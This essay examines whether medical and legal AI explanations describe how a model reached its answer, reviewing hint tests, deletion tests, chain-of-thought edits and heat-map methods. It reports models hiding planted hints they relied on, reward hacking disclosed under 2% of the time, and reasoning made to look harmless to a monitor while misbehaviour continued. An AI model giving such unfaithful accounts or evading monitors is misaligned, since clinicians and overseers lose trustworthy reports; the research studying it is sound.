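# When AI in medicine or law should decline to explain its reasoning

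## What does an AI system offer when it explains itself?

Hospitals, law firms and courts use AI systems to suggest diagnoses, search case law, draft arguments and estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and produce text themselves. A language model can give reasons for its output in fluent clinical or legal prose whenever a user asks, but researchers have documented many cases in which those reasons do not describe how the model arrived at the output. Doctors, lawyers and the people who depend on them therefore face the question of whether a system should sometimes decline to explain its reasoning and, if so, what it should offer instead.

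Suppose a clinician tells a diagnostic assistant about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium during the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The clinician asks what further tests are most likely to show, and the assistant's answer is a low level of parathyroid hormone. When the clinician asks why, the assistant replies that the facial features, the heart defect and the mother's substance use suggest DiGeorge syndrome, in which a missing piece of chromosome 22 leaves the parathyroid glands underdeveloped.

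The conversation is invented, but the case is a real exam question. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the frontier, which chose that answer and cited five concepts in support. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. With the jaw and palate gone, the answer stayed the same. With the heart defect gone, the model switched to a sign of blocked bowel. Removing the mother's substance use made no difference. So two of the five cited reasons look decorative, and one of them includes the cleft palate, which any textbook entry on the syndrome would list. (Of the three that passed, two were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", which are closer to the conclusion than to evidence for it.)

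### Process account and justification

The assistant's reply could be a *process account*, which describes how the system actually arrived at its output, or a *justification*, which gives reasons and evidence that support the output. A reader can check a justification regardless of how the system produced the output. For example, a clinician can look up whether cleft palate is common in DiGeorge syndrome, but no textbook can show whether the cleft palate moved this model towards its answer.

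An explanation can help someone check an answer without accurately describing how the system reached it, and the reverse is also possible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that gets a diagnosis right by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but it is a false account of how the model produced it. They add that the explanation could also lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors.

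An explanation can also describe accurately how a model reached its answer but give no medical reason for it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line to medical exam questions telling the model which option was correct. The models often followed the hint even when it was wrong, and often without mentioning it. A model that wrote that it chose option B because the prompt named option B would be giving this kind of explanation.

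In ordinary English, "because" can introduce either a reason that supports an output or an account of what produced it, and official definitions do not always separate the two. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or its process. Only a further principle, explanation accuracy, requires the explanation to be true of the system, and this is separate from whether the output is right. Barez and colleagues use "explanation" only for an account of why and how the model produced its output. Two people could therefore disagree about whether an AI system must explain itself only because they define explanation differently.

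Phillips and colleagues open with a story that shows how a justification alone can build trust. The father of one of them had cancer. His oncologist described the state of the disease, went through the treatment options and answered questions, and the father came to trust the treatment and feel like a partner in it. The story doesn't describe the oncologist's own thought process in reaching the treatment plan.

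People are also unreliable when they explain their own choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 experiments, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Barez and colleagues still think it is fair to ask more of a machine. In critical fields, cross-examination, documents and licensing provide checks on a professional's reasoning, whereas people often accept a model's text without checking it. Training can also teach a model to hide its objectives. Finally, researchers may examine a model's internals in ways that would not be allowed with a person, though their tools for doing so are still limited.

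### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses two terms that have become standard. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output, and *plausible* if it convinces the reader. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge gives legal weight to a process that did not occur.

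A judge cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not have needed the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the answers with nicer-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights reflected the system's reasoning.

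Some published medical research treats a model's written reasoning as evidence of how it reached its answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored the written reasoning of ten models against that of an expert panel, over 3,033 pairings of case and model. Reasoning scores rose and fell with diagnosis scores (a rank correlation of 0.85), and the paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. The correlation doesn't rule it out, because a model that picked its diagnosis by pattern-matching and then wrote up the textbook case for it would score well on both when the diagnosis was right and badly on both when it was wrong. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) are more careful in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They say that their review concerns "expressed" reasoning, what a response shows on the page, and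 they treat its relation to the underlying process as a separate question.

The habit extends to *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on the technique, then checked the high-stakes fields further, partly by hand. In 14 of 35 papers on medical AI, the method or the safety argument relied on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. The same was true of 3 of 13 papers in law and finance, too few to conclude much from.

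Testing for faithfulness is harder than scoring an answer because nobody can observe a model's process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and kind of case.

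### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues hold that, to qualify as an explanation, a chain of thought must name the factors that mattered and show how they led to the output. This causal outline must be correct, but it need not list every calculation in the network. They divide the requirement into four conditions.

- *Causal relevance*: every stated step must make a difference to the answer. The newborn's cleft palate fails, since the model gave the same answer without it.
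- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion must come from the stated reasoning and not from something else. Suppose a referral letter mentions suspected gout, the model outputs gout because of the letter, and its text derives the diagnosis entirely from the swollen toe.
- *Completeness*: the text must disclose every critical factor. A model might truthfully report a shadow on a chest X-ray and leave out that it also relied on a mark from the portable scanner used for the sickest patients.
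- *Soundness*: the steps must meet the standards of the field. A model that infers a bacterial infection from fever alone, and writes exactly that, fails.

The conditions overlap, since the gout example fails both completeness and dependence. Tests of them are also imperfect. Jiang and colleagues point out that if deleting a step does not change the answer, the model may never have used that step, or the step may have repeated information still present elsewhere. The model may have used the cleft palate, for example, as evidence that the heart defect could also provide on its own.

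Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say that it is not a strict requirement, because a model may itself reason badly, but shortly afterwards call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first statement is better, because soundness is a requirement for justifications. A report of a bad inference can still be truthful, and a clinician would very much want to see it.

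### A worked example: 36 + 59

A clear case of an unfaithful account comes from arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports on the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

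The model's explanation fully justifies its answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm the sum, but it fails to describe how the model computed it. Barez and colleagues class this as a failure of completeness because the explanation leaves out the lookup, and they describe such accounts as lossy rather than false. That seems generous, because the explanation also includes a carrying step, which is not among the paths the researchers report. However, the tracing captures only part of the computation, so it cannot rule out a carry in the part it missed.

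Anthropic suggests the mismatch may arise because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do them directly and develops its own methods. If so, there is little reason to expect medicine or law to be different. Both have vast literatures of well-written reasons, and a model could learn from them what a good reason looks like without learning to decide that way.

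### The kinds of explanation in use

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be part of how the model reaches that answer. A model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem, while on an easy one they may have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness may therefore vary from task to task.

When an AI system gives reasons on request, it produces them after its answer, as in the addition example. Anyone can get them by typing a follow-up question, with no access to the model's internals, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers their great attraction. Researchers are training models to report on themselves more faithfully. In one experiment reviewed in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two models to make choices using randomly set weights for each attribute of the options, then asked the models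 in a separate session how heavily they had weighted each one. The reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while models without the fine-tuning scored close to zero. The fine-tuned models' reports therefore carried some information about the weights, but even the higher correlation accounts for less than a third of the variation. The training may also have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then retrieved without monitoring any decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* judges the wider evidence on such self-access to be mixed.

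Heat maps shade the parts of an image or text that counted most toward the system's output, and feature scores rate how much each input counted, such as age or blood pressure. Both describe only a little of how the system reached its output, and their accuracy needs to be checked separately.

A guideline, trial or judgment that the system cites and the reader can open is a justification, and its value does not depend on whether the model used it. Similar cases are harder to classify, because they support the output but describe how the system reached it only if the system decides by comparing cases. Phillips and colleagues repeat an example in which a system labels a bird a cardinal because it resembles cardinals in the training set. A skin-cancer tool could likewise display past lesions with known biopsy results.

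### The range of possible responses

When the clinician asks about the newborn, then, the assistant has more options than a fluent paragraph or silence.

The most ambitious explanation is a full process account, which states which findings changed the answer, which did not, and how they combined. This is not available on request for a large language model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the traced paths behind a prompt of only tens of words, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still wrote that such tools do not scale to frontier models. A partial account is more realistic. A developer could run the deletion test and attach a note that removing the heart defect changed the answer but removing the cleft palate did not.

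The next kind of explanation is a rationale written after the fact and labelled as such. The clinician gets the same paragraph about DiGeorge syndrome, with a notice that the model generated it as an explanation and that it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Bolla and colleagues recommend treating a model's explanations as hypotheses about its reasoning, and the notice prompts the reader to do so.

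An AI system could offer only a justification, every line of which the clinician could check, and make no claim about how the model reached the diagnosis. The justification would list the known features of the syndrome, compare them with the baby's findings, note the ones that do not fit, cite a source and name the test that would confirm the diagnosis.

At the far end of the range, the assistant states its answer but declines to give any reason for it, though it may report how often its answers in such cases have proved correct. Even Phillips and colleagues accept that not every AI system needs explanations.

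From here on, *declining to explain* means withholding a process account and saying so, while still giving the output and, where possible, a justification or performance data. Declining to answer means withholding the output itself, which Phillips and colleagues want a system to do when a question falls outside its design or its confidence is too low, as when someone shows a bird classifier an apple or a blurred photograph. An assistant may have good grounds for its answer about the newborn but no trustworthy account of how it got there. Saying so matters because the clinician asked why the assistant chose this diagnosis and will naturally take an unlabelled justification as the answer.

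## How often do a language model's stated reasons misreport how it reached its answer?

To test a language model's stated reasons, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions it, edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or edit the facts of the case and check whether the answer changes and whether the model mentions the edited facts. Measured rates of misreporting range from about one case in ten to nearly every case. Some of that spread comes from real differences between models, and a good deal of it comes from how researchers count misreporting.

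### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, because the hint probably caused the switch. If the model's stated reasoning derives C from the facts of the question and doesn't mention the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

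Turpin and colleagues (2023) put the correct option in the same position in all of the prompt's example questions, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 began to favour that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, it was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

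In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get the 0.8.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports more recent results from the six-hint test, run on 12 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), including several flagship models from late 2025 and early 2026. Over 498 questions, written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored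 56.3% and 81.0%.

These figures are much better than those from 2025, but the comparison is unreliable. Young reported an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 59% in Chua and Evans's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between studies.

The choice of judge matters a great deal even within one study. Young also scored the same cases with keyword rules, and a panel of three models judged the cases that the rules did not settle.

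| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

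The two methods agreed barely more often than chance on the professor hint. This is probably because the keyword rules accept any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then reaches C through its own argument passes the first test and may fail the second. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. A clinician might accept the looser keyword standard, since the reader learns of the hint even from a passing mention.

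By the stricter count, models least often acknowledged the two hints with the closest parallels in a hospital. The professor hint resembles a senior colleague's opinion in a referral letter, and the earlier-conversation hint resembles a diagnosis carried over from a previous visit. Models may acknowledge helpful hints even less often. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

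Readers often see only the final answer, not the reasoning that comes before it. Using a keyword search alone, Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. The gap could also have a simpler cause, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of a line or two has no room to mention the hint. Either way, a clinician who reads only the reply usually doesn't learn about the hint.

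Afolabi and colleagues tested whether three leading commercial models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would mention a hint that influenced their answers to medical questions. They took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, added a line to each naming a wrong option as correct, and asked for an answer with two to four sentences of reasoning. The models chose the named option in 74% to 85% of cases, and Gemini's accuracy dropped from 87% to 13%. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 of its 100 responses, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint.

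The zeros probably slightly understate how often the models admitted using the hint, because the detector looked for phrases containing the word "hint" and would have missed a vaguer admission. Even if it is reasonable for a model to accept an answer its user states, a clinician who pastes in a colleague's wrong diagnosis needs to know whether the system reached the same conclusion independently. In these tests, the explanation usually didn't reveal that the model had relied on the user's answer.

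The same researchers found that the subtler cue from 2023 no longer had much effect. When the worked examples in the prompt all had B as the correct answer, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

### Is silence about the hint a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts an explanation as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. Written reasoning compresses a computation that runs along many paths at once, so it can leave out the hint while correctly reporting other factors that affected the answer.

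In one study of three small models, the hint test gave the usual poor result, labelling at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful in every setting. The study then ran other tests on the texts labelled unfaithful. One test replaced the whole text with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the text had been affecting the answer. Another test retrained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

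Next, the researchers asked each question many times, because if a model leaves out the hint only to shorten its account of its reasoning, some attempts should mention it. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and for two less conversational hints the extra attempts made little difference.

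This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts. A model that mentioned the hint in one attempt in seven would still reach 90% after 16 attempts, but a clinician normally reads only one answer. The automated judge was also poor at spotting mentions. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught only 31% of the real ones. Over 16 attempts, even a few false positives can inflate the result considerably. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held, but they report no such check for the repeated attempts.

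Their best argument comes from splitting the hint's influence in two. Write *p*(question, reasoning) for the probability that the model gives to the hinted option when it has that question and that reasoning text in front of it. Then, averaged over many questions:

- direct effect = *p*(hinted question, original reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = *p*(original question, hinted reasoning) − *p*(original question, original reasoning)

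"Hinted reasoning" is text that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. The indirect effect measures how that text affects the answer once the hint is removed. For the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and wasn't only added after the model had settled on one.

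That corrects the claim that written reasoning has no effect on the answer. But in the earlier gout example, the referral letter may lead the model to argue from the swollen toe, and that argument may then produce the answer. The letter's indirect effect would be large, and the doctor still wouldn't find out about its influence. Zaman and Srivastava would call the explanation incomplete, while Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful because it fails their completeness condition. Both would agree that it omits what the doctor most needs to know. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable amount of it is dangerous.

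The hint test can also underestimate misreporting, because a model that always mentioned the planted hints it used could still misdescribe everything else about how it reached its answer.

### Editing the written steps

Researchers can also test a model's stated reasoning by altering it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then let the model answer. If the answer depends on the stated steps, cutting them short or adding mistakes should change it. The size of this effect varied widely from task to task.

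Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied this method to medicine as part of an audit covering 14 models, four sets of medical exam questions and about 364,000 generated responses. They cut off the reasoning partway, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two neighbouring steps, then had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was within 1.6 percentage points. They also asked nine of the open models to answer with no written reasoning. The median model's accuracy was 0.4 points higher that way, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 12.1 points higher.

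A model that can already produce an answer may not need the steps it writes. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the square root of 144. A model can recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure for square roots or match the question to similar ones in its training data, and it may do all three at once. If the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its reasoning, it still answers 12. Other researchers have called this the Hydra effect, because when they block one route inside the model, another takes over. Written reasoning also adds little on many exam questions, such as which drug prevents altitude sickness, because the model either has the fact or lacks it.

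A model's written reasoning helps cause its answer on harder problems, where the model may have nowhere else to keep its intermediate results. Tests on exam questions therefore probably examine written reasoning where it affects the answer least. They are much weaker evidence about harder cases, such as a patient with six conditions and ten years of notes.

The edits were also mild. The model could still see the full question and write new steps to replace the missing ones. The changed number was picked at random from the text and shifted by at most seven, which may not matter in a paragraph about a drug's side effects. Heavier edits have the opposite problem, since the model may do worse because the damaged text looks unlike anything it would write, even if the missing step was unimportant.

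The models may also have seen the exam questions in training. To check for this, Xu and colleagues shuffled the answer options for GPT-4o-mini, and its accuracy on three question sets fell from 77% to 39%. If that is right, much of its score depended on the order of the options, which an explanation giving only medical reasons would not reveal. The drop is large, but it comes from one small model and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

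### Removing the evidence that a model cites

The newborn case in the previous section used the third kind of test, in which researchers edit the question. Afolabi and colleagues asked their three commercial models for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then edited the question by blacking out one quotation at a time and asked it again.

One question is about a six-month-old boy with Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. He has light skin, silver hair and white blood cells containing many bacteria-filled pockets. The model listed three clues, the first being "recurrent bacterial infections". If those words are blacked out, his several hospital stays for bacterial infections are still in the next sentence, so getting the same answer from the model would not show that the clue was unimportant.

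Across all the questions, removing a single stated step changed the answer only 10% to 12% of the time. The finding that about a tenth of the stated steps are individually causal comes from this result. The test can miss steps that matter in combination. If a diagnosis rests on three clues, any two of which are enough, removing any one would not change it, so none of the three would count as causal.

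Afolabi and colleagues add that removing steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", and their own numbers point the other way. ChatGPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Removals spoiled the right answers 5% of the time and repaired the wrong ones 31% of the time. But 5% of 92 is between four and five answers, and 31% of 8 is between two and three, so the harm was greater, and accuracy duly slipped from 92% to 90%. (For Claude the main text gives a drop of one point and the appendix a drop of eight.)

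Five physicians and ten lay people also rated the three models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT, rating it 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy, against 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay raters trusted ChatGPT and Claude almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.91. Physicians found ChatGPT's replies more complete and accurate, but lay people tended to find them harder to understand. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the raters saw only short replies and could not know what had produced them. But they do suggest that lay readers are poor judges even of the medical content, which someone can check.

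Bolla and colleagues ran their deletion test on 150 exam questions and six models, five of them open. Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The reasons given for correct answers scored worse than those given for wrong ones, with removal changing the answer 21.2% of the time when the model had been right and 39.8% when it had been wrong. For MiniMax-M2.5, the rates were 9% and 41%.

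The explanation already given for the square root of 144 must partly apply here. When a model has a diagnosis firmly stored, many features of the case point to it, and removing one doesn't change the answer. The results by question difficulty fit this explanation. MiniMax changed its answer after 3.5% of removals on the easy questions and 38.2% on the hard ones, although there were only 23 hard questions.

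The study cannot rule out a less interesting explanation, which is that wrong answers are often unstable. A model that is half guessing may change its answer after any edit to the question, and the test would count this as evidence that the deleted reason mattered. Bolla and colleagues also had each question paraphrased three times with the clinical content kept the same. Averaged over the six models, the answer changed about 22% of the time, nearly as often as when a cited reason was deleted. For OpenBioLLM-8B, paraphrasing changed far more answers than deletion did (51% against 28%), while for MedGemma and the DeepSeek model, deletion changed considerably more. This comparison is rough because a paraphrase alters the whole question and a deletion only a phrase. The researchers also asked each unedited question ten times, which provides a more direct control. On average, about 12% of a model's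 answers differed from its usual one. That is roughly half the rate after a deletion, so deletion does seem to have an effect of its own, though for OpenBioLLM-8B the two rates were almost the same, at 27% and 28%. The researchers did not use these repeats as a baseline for the deletion test, so their figures don't show how much of the gap between right and wrong answers comes from instability.

The researchers' finding about consistency has the same weakness. The more consistently the models repeated an answer, the less their stated reasons affected it (a correlation of −0.47), but instability in the answers alone would produce the same pattern. In the newborn case, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism passed the deletion test, but neither appears among the findings in the published summary of the question, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

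The claim that correct answers are less faithful needs a better experiment, one that compares the effect of each deletion with how often the answer to the same question changes without any edits. A correct answer is still no sign that the model reached it for the reasons it gave, and this weaker claim is the one that matters in a clinic.

### From acute to chronic

Xu and colleagues changed the facts in a question and then looked at the answer and the reasoning together. In their main example, the question is which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the options are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B identifies the condition, writes that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly picks acetazolamide.

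The researchers then change one word so that the question asks about *chronic* mountain sickness, a different illness that affects people who live at high altitude for years. The model now writes that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", goes through the treatment of the acute form and picks acetazolamide again. That may well still be the best of the four answers, but the model's reasoning is about the wrong illness.

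One study made 10,615 edits to patient descriptions across 11 open models. The edits changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or switched mild to severe and acute to chronic. The models' responses fall into four groups.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

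The 72.9% rate of what they call decoupling doesn't depend much on how they detected mentions. Their word-matching rule was crude, but when a language model judged the same texts by meaning, the rate was 74.3%.

Two physicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither the edit nor anything else had clearly made a different answer correct. Keeping the answer was therefore usually right, and failing to mention the edit does not necessarily make an explanation misleading. If a question asks how a drug works and the patient's age changes from 40 to 75, a good explanation has no reason to mention the age. Xu and colleagues concede that a model might process the new fact, treat it as irrelevant and leave it out of the explanation. They call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, which is a weaker claim than saying that it misdescribes what did.

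The right-hand column, which deserves more attention than it gets, covers cases where the edit changed the answer, so an accurate account of the model's reasoning would mention the edit. The stated reasoning did so in 2.9 cases out of 19.5, or about 15%. This is in effect a hint test with clinical facts in place of hints, and the rate is lower than in most of the hint tests. Two physicians examined 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one of those 10, the answer for a patient who appeared to have sepsis changed to non-urgent after the patient's age or sex was edited.

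### How far the results reach

Most of the models in the medical studies are small or old. The open models that Xu and colleagues tested have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, while the largest model Young tested has 685 billion. Xu and colleagues also audited GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they stored only these models' answer letters, not their reasoning, so the 72.9% figure doesn't cover them. Afolabi and colleagues tested leading models on 100 questions, but stronger models have since replaced them.

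All three medical studies used multiple-choice exams. Jiang and colleagues surveyed methods for scoring clinical reasoning and rated faithfulness the least well covered part of the field. They found only one clinical study that removed evidence to test what caused the model's answer, and it also used multiple-choice questions. The cases that matter most to a hospital, which involve reading and weighing long records, are largely untested.

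No study here establishes what share of a current frontier model's stated reasons is false, so it would be a mistake to tell a doctor that 73% or 90% of them are. Young's test shows some signs of improvement. The newer DeepSeek model acknowledged 89.9% of hints, compared with 74.8% for the older one, and the newer Qwen model acknowledged 68.3%, compared with 56.3%.

Every model given a hint test left out some of the hints that had changed its answers, and even the best left out one in ten. Neither a model's size nor the length of its reasoning predicted how well it would do. Accurate answers, or answers that agree when the question is repeated, don't show that the stated reasons are complete either. Anyone who wants to treat a model's stated reasons as an account of how it reached its answer therefore needs a test of that model on that kind of case. Without one, it is reasonable to assume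 that important causes may be missing.

### Training and testing for better reports

Instructing models to follow their written reasoning does not seem to help. When Xu and colleagues told two models to make sure their final answer followed from the steps they had written, the study's overall measure of how the models responded to edits changed by no more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training can make a model's stated reasons more accurate. In Chua and Evans's test, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without that training. But Chen and colleagues found that further training of this kind brought modest gains and then levelled off. When their models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring during training, they disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Barez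 and colleagues also describe work by Tanneru and colleagues, who penalised inconsistent explanations directly. This partly succeeded, but the models reverted to merely plausible reasons on complex problems.

Training on the reasoning text can also backfire. Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving. A developer who rewards medical explanations for pleasing physicians could have a similar problem, because the reward depends on how the explanations read and not on whether they accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

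Testing is more practical, because a hospital or developer can do it without access to the model's internals. The tester would need to ask the original question several times to see how much the answer varies, then ask the edited question several times and compare. A change well beyond the normal variation is evidence that the edited fact mattered, and the tester can then check whether the explanation mentions it. None of the medical studies took both of these steps in full. They require many extra queries for each case, which is manageable in an evaluation before the system goes into use but less so on a ward round.

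Barez and colleagues suggest training a second model to recognise reasoning that did not cause the answer, but they leave open whether it would learn more than surface features of the text. Zaman and Srivastava have a similar doubt about training models to report planted hints. In the work they discuss, the tests closely resembled the training examples, so a good score may show only that the model has learned to mention that kind of hint. A hospital would learn more by testing the model with cues found in its own records, such as an outdated diagnosis copied from one note to the next, provided the developer had not already trained the model on those cues.

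## Are heat maps, feature scores and simple models more truthful?

Many of the AI tools that hospitals use classify images or produce risk scores without writing any reasons. Separate software explains the output with a picture or a set of numbers, which it calculates from the model's internals or from the model's responses to altered inputs. This seems to be an advantage over a language model's stated reasons, but several popular methods have failed tests of whether they report what the model used. Even a correct calculation may not answer the doctor's question. The main alternative is a model simple enough for people to read directly.

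### How the software makes them

GradCAM is a common way of making heat maps for image classifiers. The classifier's last image-processing layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. GradCAM calculates how strongly each grid affects the score for a given diagnosis, then adds the grids together, weighted by those effects. The total, laid over the X-ray in colour, is the heat map. A typical grid has 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 143 × 143 pixels.

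A heat map shows which parts of an image were relevant to the network's output, but not how the network used them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its heat map for "transverse flute".

SHAP, the most common method for explaining risk scores, divides the difference between one patient's score and the model's average score among the patient's features. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes a patient whose predicted risk is 15%, against an average of 10%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1.

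A simplified version without the medication shows where such numbers come from. The patient's risk is now 16%, and the software estimates what the model would predict from only some of the features.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Age only | 11% |
| Blood pressure only | 13% |
| Both | 16% |

Age adds 1 point if it comes first (10 to 11) and 3 points if it comes after blood pressure (13 to 16), so its score is the average, 2. Blood pressure adds 3 points or 5, so its score is 4. The two scores add up to the full difference of 6. With *d* features, and *v*(*S*) for the predicted risk when the model knows only the features in the set *S*, the score of feature *i* is

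Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. For 46 features, the full calculation would need about 70 trillion predictions, so the software usually takes a shortcut or a sample.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills in values, often from other patients. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that fill in these values in different ways, and the versions can rank the same patient's features differently.

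LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original record most, and uses the sum's weights as the feature scores.

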